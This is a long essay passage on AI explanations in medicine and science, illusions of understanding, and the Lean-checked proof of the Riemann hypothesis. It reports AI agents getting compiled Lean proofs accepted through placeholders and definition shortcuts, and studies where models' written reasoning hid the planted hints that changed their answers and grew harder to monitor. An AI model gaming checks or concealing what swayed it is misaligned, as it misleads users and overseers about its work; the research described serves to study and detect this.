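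Even the genuine explanations have a weakness, because the team adjusted the explanation method to agree better with medical knowledge but did not change the network that sets the dose. After the adjustment, specialists judged 74.3% of the listed items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But if the network had learned something false, as the pneumonia models did about asthma, this method could have hidden the error from the doctors who would have objected to it.

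Giving clinicians wrong advice is a harder test than giving them wrong explanations, and many studies leave it out. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but it includes only cases in which the AI was right. Explanations would therefore have looked helpful even if they only made people more likely to agree with the AI.

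In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues randomly varied what clinicians saw alongside written cases of hospital patients, including advice from systematically biased models, with or without explanations. Lim and colleagues report that explanations did not improve results when clinicians did not really understand what the explanations implied. Jabbour and colleagues still recommended that developers work with clinicians, describe models in simple language and test whether the descriptions help.

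In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a small British study, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) gave 23 health professionals ten invented cases of cancer patients with COVID-19, along with recommendations from a model called CORONET on whether to admit each patient. The first five cases came with only a score, and the next five added charts showing which factors had raised or lowered it. The charts did not significantly change the professionals' trust in the model, satisfaction with it or understanding of it.

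In one case in each set, CORONET wrongly recommended sending the patient home. The tool estimates how severe COVID-19 is likely to be, but these two patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment. A chart of the factors behind the score cannot show that the model does not account for chemotherapy complications, but a doctor who knows this can spot both errors without the chart. This is knowledge of when a result would fail, and it fits London's proposal to label each system with its purpose.

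How an AI words its advice can matter too. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians to respond to written summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis. Participants could send medical help, or call the police if they thought the man might turn violent. Some received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

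Without AI, participants showed no significant bias. When clinicians received instructions from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The model swayed other participants about as much, so clinical experience gave little protection. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the bias disappeared. The flag came with no further explanation, but it left participants to decide how to respond.

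The softer wording made clinicians less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. When an *unbiased* model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so rose 2.74-fold, but when it only flagged a risk, the odds rose 1.57-fold. The better wording therefore depends on how often the AI is right.

Larger reviews also report mixed results. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, visual or case-based explanations helped clinicians interpret the AI's output or make better diagnoses. In 22, including some of the same studies, the format mattered, and certain styles added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies and found that the type of explanation may make a difference. Showing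 doctors similar past cases or naming familiar medical concepts was associated with better decisions in several studies. Highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the AI mostly improved doctors' opinions of the AI. They call the evidence "methodologically fragile", so it is too early to conclude that explanations cannot work, but hospitals have little reason to assume that adding one will make doctors better at catching errors.

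### Evidence from patients

Most of this research measures only the doctor's answer. Strong and colleagues found favourable results in 121 of their 140 studies, but most measured short-term performance on a task. Of 26 studies on treatment decisions, only four measured what happened to patients. London's argument needs evidence about patient outcomes, and Hatherley and colleagues were right that it was lacking when they wrote.

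The best current example is a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its results, covering about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists read one group's mammograms with help from AI, while two radiologists read each mammogram in the other group without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

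The trial supports London's argument, because it shows a benefit from the AI without anyone having to explain how the AI reads a mammogram. It also largely answers Hatherley and colleagues' objection. The researchers measured what radiologists achieved with the AI, so the result already includes the effect of any tendency to ignore or misread its advice.

The benefit to patients remains somewhat uncertain. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain. The share of cancers that screening missed fell by more, from 26.2% to 19.5%, but partly because screening with AI found more cancers overall, some of which might never have caused harm.

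The trial's overall result is also not enough for a radiologist to decide what to do about a particular scan, or to judge who is more likely to be right when the radiologist and the AI disagree. Even with AI, screening missed about one cancer in five, and an average does not identify which women had those cancers. The trial did not compare AI with and without explanations, so a version that gave better reasons might have caught more of the remaining cancers, or fewer.

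### Reviewing every case, or a sample

In the United States, whether a clinician can understand an AI's advice partly determines how strictly the government regulates it. Software that supports medical decisions can count as a medical device, which subjects it to rigorous testing under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. A 2016 provision exempts much of this software if, among other conditions, health professionals can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that in effect their review replaces some of the FDA's.

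Yoon and colleagues point out that the rule's wording doesn't make clear how much the clinician must understand. No deep neural network would qualify if a doctor had to follow the model's inner workings. But if a list of the main factors were enough, the shuffled explanations in the insulin study might have qualified, since they looked like something a doctor could review. The experiments are a reason to read the rule strictly, and to ask developers for evidence that clinicians who see the basis for recommendations catch the bad ones.

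The exemption also affects who takes the blame. Yoon and colleagues imagine an AI that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A doctor who could see the faulty reasoning and went along with it bears more responsibility than one who could not. A developer that makes its software reviewable may thus face less scrutiny and pass some of the liability to the doctor, which is fair only if the doctor has a real chance to find the fault.

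In urgent cases, the doctor often has no time to examine why the software recommends a drug. Lim and colleagues cite a study of children in cardiac arrest, in which each extra minute before the ambulance crew arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%. It would make little sense to exempt software used in such cases because the doctor could in theory review it, and somebody needs to have tested it beforehand.

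Utah is trying an approach that does not depend on a clinician reviewing every case. In October 2026, according to *Becker's Hospital Review*, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then reviews a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

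London recommends something close to this, with a narrow task and continued monitoring. The early stages can catch common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1% of prescriptions, the chance of seeing none would be 37% in the first 100 prescriptions and less than 1% in the first 500. For a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 would still be about 61%. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake, which the experiments give little reason to expect.

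A physician who must approve each prescription can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. A physician who checks a weekly sample can notice that the AI has started making mistakes and protect later patients, but most of those already affected will have to notice the problem themselves. They will usually have time to do so if the prescription is for an acne cream, but may not if it is for the wrong dose of insulin.

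## Explanations that leave people feeling they understand when they do not

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

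The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to later researchers' calculations. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Education doesn't eliminate it. In another study that Gaviria and Corredor cite, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday technology such as wifi.

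An explanation that reads smoothly can strengthen the illusion of understanding in several ways. People judge their understanding partly by how easily they take something in. They also confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. People also mistake others' knowledge for their own. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, cite experiments in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it. Students who answered test questions with AI help also overestimated what they knew.

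None of this makes anyone better able to use or repair the thing explained. A reader only has to recognise that each step seems to follow from the last, and may not notice that a step is missing until they try to fix a broken zipper, for example, and have to work it out. Missing steps are even harder to notice in AI-written text because, as Spinellis notes of code, language models produce work that looks plausible even when it is faulty.

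### Three illusions in science

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, worry that AI will lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. The first danger they describe is the illusion of explanatory depth. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may wrongly conclude that she understands it, because a model can predict well while capturing little of the process that produced the data. The pneumonia models predicted deaths well, but anyone who read them as an explanation of survival would have concluded that asthma protects patients.

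They call the second danger the *illusion of exploratory breadth*. Scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires, which are easy to put online, became more common than measurements of behavior. If psychologists replaced human participants with language models, they might neglect questions that a model cannot answer by producing text.

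The third is the *illusion of objectivity*, in which scientists believe that an AI has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. Some researchers hope that AI peer reviewers will be free of favouritism, for example, but an AI reviewer would still reflect its training data and its developers' choices. Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* describes how computer scientists put ChatGPT through the Milgram experiment, a famous study of obedience. Of the simulated participants, 75% gave shocks of 300 volts or more, much as people had. The model's training text very probably included accounts of Milgram's results, so it may have been repeating a well-known finding, and the match does not show that it can stand in for people in general.

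In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) asks whether scientists in general suffer from such illusions, since every scientific explanation is incomplete. A complete one would require knowing every variable and condition involved. Messeri and Crockett can reply that an illusion is a false belief about how much one understands, so a scientist who knows the limits of her model does not have one, even though her explanation is incomplete.

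Their argument is weaker on evidence. They show that people in general misjudge their own understanding and that scientists are using AI more, but they do not measure whether scientists who use AI hold the false beliefs they describe. They acknowledge that some of these problems are older than AI, and they expect the dangers to persist as AI improves. That seems right for explanatory depth, because a scientist could have a perfect prediction and still not know why it came true. It is less clear for exploratory breadth, since a more capable AI could test more kinds of hypotheses.

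Messeri and Crockett suggest that the risk may be low when people use AI for tasks within their own expertise. Experts are more likely to spot a bad answer. But if graduates overestimate their understanding most in their own field, experts may also be quick to feel that they have followed an AI's explanation.

### Unfaithful explanations and useless ones

An AI's explanation of its own answer can fail in two ways. It may be *unfaithful*, meaning that it includes reasons that played no part in the answer or omits one that did. Or it may be faithful but not help the reader predict or correct anything. Suppose a bank's AI explains that it rejected a loan because the applicant resembled people who had defaulted. This might be true, but a loan officer could not tell from it whether a larger deposit would have changed the decision.

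An unfaithful explanation can still help someone understand a result. If an AI guesses the answer to a math problem and then writes a valid derivation, the reader can check the derivation and learn from it, even though the AI did not use it to reach the answer. But the derivation gives no reason to expect the AI's next guess to be right. Faithfulness matters most to people who want to predict what the AI will do, or to find out whether something improper influenced it.

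Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had swayed it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

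Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases, though the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently disclose hints more often.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run and score the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier score, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Young mainly used another AI to judge whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted any mention of certain key phrases, gave 82.6% overall. For hints about an expert's opinion, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Models apparently almost always mentioned the expert, but much less often presented the expert's opinion as a reason for their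 answer.

People who read only a model's final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say (2026)*, a case-by-case study of the same experiment, found that the reasoning and the answer diverged 55.4% of the time. The hints always pointed to wrong answers, so readers would mostly have seen a case for a wrong answer with no mention of the hint behind it.

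The models were also less likely to disclose the kinds of influence that ordinary users exert. They disclosed a hint 79.4% of the time when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. A user who mentions an expert's opinion, or what the AI said yesterday, may therefore get an argument for the same view that seems independent.

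It is hard to say how far these results apply to the newest models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing (2026)* finds that a task's difficulty affects how much a model's written reasoning shapes its answer, so a model may be more faithful on some tasks than others. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. They also found that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning.

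### Whether explanations help with prediction

Even an imperfect explanation may help people predict what an AI will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. They asked each model to judge a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain its answer. A second AI then predicted how the first would judge another patient who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

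(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 possible errors, for a score of 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations of themselves helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so these self-explanations seem to contain information that other models lack. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

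People appear to gain more confidence than accuracy from a model's explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after showing them its answer to a related question. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy therefore rose by about 5% of the distance to a perfect score, while confidence rose by about 65% of the distance to the top of its scale.

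Participants did especially badly when the new question reversed an assumption in the first. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Explanations sometimes made predictions worse. One participant abandoned a correct prediction after reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, which had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. Overall, participants became much more confident in their predictions after reading the explanations, but not much more accurate. This was a small study of an old model, and some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, because participants always saw the explanation on their second look.

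### Believing, trusting and learning

Explanations can also make people believe false things. In an experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), 589 people judged whether news headlines were true. An AI that wrongly called a headline true or false misled people more when it also gave reasons, and its deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not logically support their conclusions. Readers evidently did some checking, but invented facts are much harder to notice than faulty logic.

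In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared how confident people were in an AI's answers with how often those answers were right. People who read the AI's normal explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how certain the model was. Developers could easily make this change, but it only helps readers judge how far to trust an answer, without helping them understand why it is correct.

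*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, who learned about a topic from either an AI's summary or ordinary web links and then wrote advice about it. Those who had used the AI wrote sparser and less original advice, and other people were less likely to adopt it, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. The AI users also reported that their knowledge was shallower, so they were at least partly aware of the problem. They seem to have learned less because they did less to find and combine information themselves, as happened with the students who let an agent write their code.

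### What reduces false understanding

One remedy is to ask people to explain the result in their own words. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments show that this lowers their confidence that they understand it, but it may do so indiscriminately. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works also gave lower ratings to their understanding of unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Two of the three experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, so rating the same things twice does not fully explain the drop.

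Explaining back might therefore make a reviewer more cautious without showing her which part of the result she has misunderstood. If she sees the AI as the expert, failing to explain its answer might even make her defer to it more. In earlier work by the same laboratory, people who had failed to explain something were more inclined to adopt the views of professional economists than those of the general public. To avoid this deference, someone who knows the subject could check her explanation and show her what is missing.

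Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves first, while others had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, these designs reduced overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer when one could have noticed the mistake. But the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also liked the most effective designs least, so staff who can choose their own tools may avoid the ones that best reduce overreliance.

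Showing people both sides of an argument has also had some success. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had people check factual claims using either AI explanations or passages from a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate. The AI users were faster but relied too much on explanations that were wrong. When the AI argued both for and against each claim, people relied on it less blindly, but they did not significantly outperform those who used search. Seeing a fluent case for the opposite conclusion probably helps, but readers still have to find out which case is true.

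Explanations alone can reduce overreliance on AI when they make its answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to find the way out of mazes with an AI's help. People who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard, but not when it was easier. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In a hard maze, following a suggested route to see whether it hits a wall takes much less work than finding a route from scratch.

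Many explanations may fail because they give people nothing easy to check. If an AI lists the factors behind an insulin dose, checking the list can take a doctor as much knowledge as choosing the dose. A good explanation would point to something the reader can verify independently, such as a passage in a document or a calculation she can repeat.

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough to stop them from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor had some participants rate their understanding under time pressure while remembering patterns and syllables, and found no direct effect on the illusion of understanding. People who were better at analytical reasoning overestimated themselves less, but employers cannot easily give their staff that trait.

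### Testing for real understanding

The clearest way to tell whether someone understands something or only seems to is to ask them a what-if question and have them answer before they see the outcome. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, which Heck recommends to expose illusions of understanding.

Mayne and colleagues provide a good example. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that will kill four men if it continues straight, or four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The explanation is easy to follow, and most readers would probably say they understood the decision.

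One test is to swap the men and the women. The stated principle does not mention sex, and the numbers are still equal, so a careful reader will predict that the car continues straight ahead. But GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the four men. The reader understood the explanation without learning what determined the choice.

The pattern of wrong predictions helps show why an explanation failed. If its readers confidently make the same wrong prediction, as they would here, it is probably unfaithful. If they disagree, or do no better than people who saw only the original answer, the explanation may be faithful but too vague to use. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question, so a tester should also repeat the question to check that the model did not switch answers at random.

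The same method can test whether people understand a result rather than the AI that produced it. A farmer who has read a monsoon forecast could say what she would do if the chance of a false start were 40% instead of 10%, and an agricultural adviser could judge whether her answer makes sense.

When there are only two possible answers, one correct prediction is weak evidence of understanding, because a guess is right half the time. Guessing would produce five correct predictions in a row only about 3% of the time. Some of the what-if questions should also have a different answer from the original case, since many of Hong and Roth's participants predicted correctly just by assuming that the AI would give the same answer again.

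## Machine-checked proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians can now establish that a result is correct even when nobody could answer a what-if question about its proof. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the field's most famous open problem, and admitted that he had not mastered large parts of it. Within two days other mathematicians had confirmed that it was correct using the proof assistant Lean.

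Mathematicians first faced something like this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries have different colors. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) recounts how Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations and used thousands of hours of computer time to check them. Critics asked whether the code might contain bugs, and whether a truth that nobody could fully see still meant much. Mathematicians later formalized the theorem in a proof assistant, which largely settled the worry about bugs but not the question about meaning.

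### How a proof assistant works

Formalizing a theorem means writing both its statement and its proof in code. The statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, needs a definition of "even", such as "equal to 2*k* for some whole number *k*". In the proof, the two numbers become 2*k* and 2*m*, and the distributive law turns their sum, 2*k* + 2*m*, into 2(*k* + *m*), which fits the definition. A textbook would leave most of this to the reader, but in Lean every step must follow from a logical rule, a definition or an earlier theorem.

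In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks the steps of a proof. The rest of Lean, which helps people and AI systems write proofs, is large and complicated, but users don't have to trust it. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. It will also reject an invalid proof from a language model. When the kernel accepts a proof, a reader can know that the conclusion follows from the axioms without understanding the argument or trusting its author.

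Until recently, formalizing a major theorem took years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. Specialists already had proofs of both theorems that they could read, but the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before any such proof.

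### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. This implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value, and thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

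Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he released no paper, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code without comments. The code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in 175,187 files. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) states that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

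The note describes the argument only in fragments. The argument builds on Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement about curves over finite fields by using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them through a chain of "theta lifts", a technique for carrying certain highly symmetric functions from one group to another. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later wrote that most of the material would probably turn out to be unnecessary.

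By that evening, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that Lean's kernel had rechecked every one, and that two independent checkers had accepted the whole proof. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Alpöge had also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe the distribution of primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27 and 37.

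The two communities based their verdict on four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier. Buzzard was responding partly to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. He wanted to explain what a reader may conclude from such code and what people still have to check.

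### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its author meant. Somebody has to compare the specification, the exact statement that the proof must establish, with the intended claim. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger that the two differ "specification risk" and assign responsibility for it to humans.

Buzzard illustrates this with a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that, for positive whole numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's version makes the same claim about "natural numbers", and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mathematician who knew the theorem well but not this convention could easily miss the mistake.

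This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalizes the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally restricts it to even numbers greater than 2 and less than 4. There are no such numbers, so the claim holds for all of them, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of what looks like a famous conjecture.

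Longer formal statements are harder to compare with the theorems they are meant to express. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which describe the sporadic groups, which belong to no general family. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

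That makes some sense, although it sounds circular. If a mistaken definition left a real sporadic group off the list, that group would be a counterexample, and Axiom's system could not have proved the theorem. This reasoning fails if a definition is so loose that every group fits it, because the theorem would then be trivial. To rule this out, people have to read the definitions or test them, for instance by confirming that each group has the right number of elements.

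Anyone checking the Riemann hypothesis had a much easier job. Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. In ordinary notation, it is:

If ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Here too the reader needs to know that the natural numbers start at 0, so that −2(*n* + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. Someone who thought they started at 1 would conclude that the formula does not exclude −2, and that the statement is therefore false. The reader also has to trust or check Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

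Another check reduced the risk that this definition was wrong. Maier reports that the proof, combined with an existing formalization, also yields Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality is that, for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than *e*^γ × *n* × ln(ln *n*), where γ is about 0.577. A person can understand this without knowing anything about the zeta function, and a badly wrong definition would probably not have led to it.

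For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper with Lean code would be wrong about roughly 13% of them.

To notice this, a person must understand the claim in the paper and the claim in the code, but doesn't need to read either proof. This is the lowest level of comprehension, though it may require specialist knowledge when the statement runs to thousands of lines.

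### Does the code compile?

Someone also has to run the code through Lean, which takes no understanding of the mathematics but can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in an isolated environment, in case it did something harmful, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

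Most people will therefore have to rely on someone else's report. But dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got identical files, which is better evidence than one referee's opinion. Sutherland also published a version that others can check without building it themselves, if they have a computer with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Authors can write "sorry" to assume a step for the time being. They can also add axioms, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes easy to prove.

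AI systems have taken such shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on a placeholder. The kernel worked correctly each time, since the conclusions followed from the definitions and assumptions in the code. But anyone who counted accepted proofs would have greatly overestimated what the AI had achieved.

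Software can catch most of these tricks. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a short file that contained only the statement and depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. Sutherland also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. People therefore had to examine a short file and the library definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. The tools would save less effort for the finite simple groups, because most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib and someone would have to check their definitions.

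### Could the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

All this depends on the kernel being correct, and in July 2026 it was not. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in the kernel.

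In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, that explains what went wrong. Lean lets people define new kinds of mathematical objects in terms of existing ones. In one unusual kind of definition, the kernel dropped part of the input before checking it, so nonsense could pass. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows in standard logic. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

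Lean users guard against such bugs by running other checkers too. But Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative checker, because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied the kernel's method for handling these definitions and shared its bug. If two checkers each miss one false proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. That calculation does not apply to checkers that share code, or to a proof designed to fool both.

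AI makes such bugs easier to find. De Moura predicts that "this is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Lean's September release notes (Lean, 2026) list three more bugs, which developers found by using AI to attack the system and then fixed. But Breitner, who develops Lean checkers, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

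Mathematicians' expectations also gave some protection. Most believe that the Collatz conjecture is true, so a disproof was bound to attract suspicion. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have looked less suspicious, because most expect that hypothesis to be true.

The best remedy so far is a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Breitner had just finished one, con-leche, when Alpöge released his code. Con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. It accepted the entire Riemann proof in just over three minutes. A similar checker, con-ron, and other checkers written in different programming languages also accepted it. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

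*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that all this only moves the problem, because trusting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system, and the AI model that wrote the proof. The AI does not belong on this list, since a correct kernel checks a proof correctly no matter what wrote it. The rest of the objection is fair. Yu and Jia point out that in 1994 a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor caused errors in some divisions, and that even a verified program runs on hardware that nobody has fully checked. Something must also check the proof that Con-leche is reliable.

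But people don't have to trust more programs when a theorem is harder. The same few programs can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists can study these programs, test them and write rival versions, which they couldn't do for each new proof of 17 million lines. To go unnoticed, a fault would also have to affect several different checkers on different machines in the same way. People still have to trust some software and hardware, but for the Riemann hypothesis it's hard to think of a realistic error that would have survived.

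### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

The Riemann proof had no prose version, so people had only the Lean code to check. Most AI-generated proofs come with a paper, and readers may assume that Lean has verified the paper's argument. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations shows why that assumption can be wrong. These equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether their solutions could "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point becomes infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can, with a paper and a version in Lean.

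Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compare the paper's argument with the Lean proof. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper contains a mistake. They object that the two arguments differ, so the Lean check does not guarantee that the paper's argument works.

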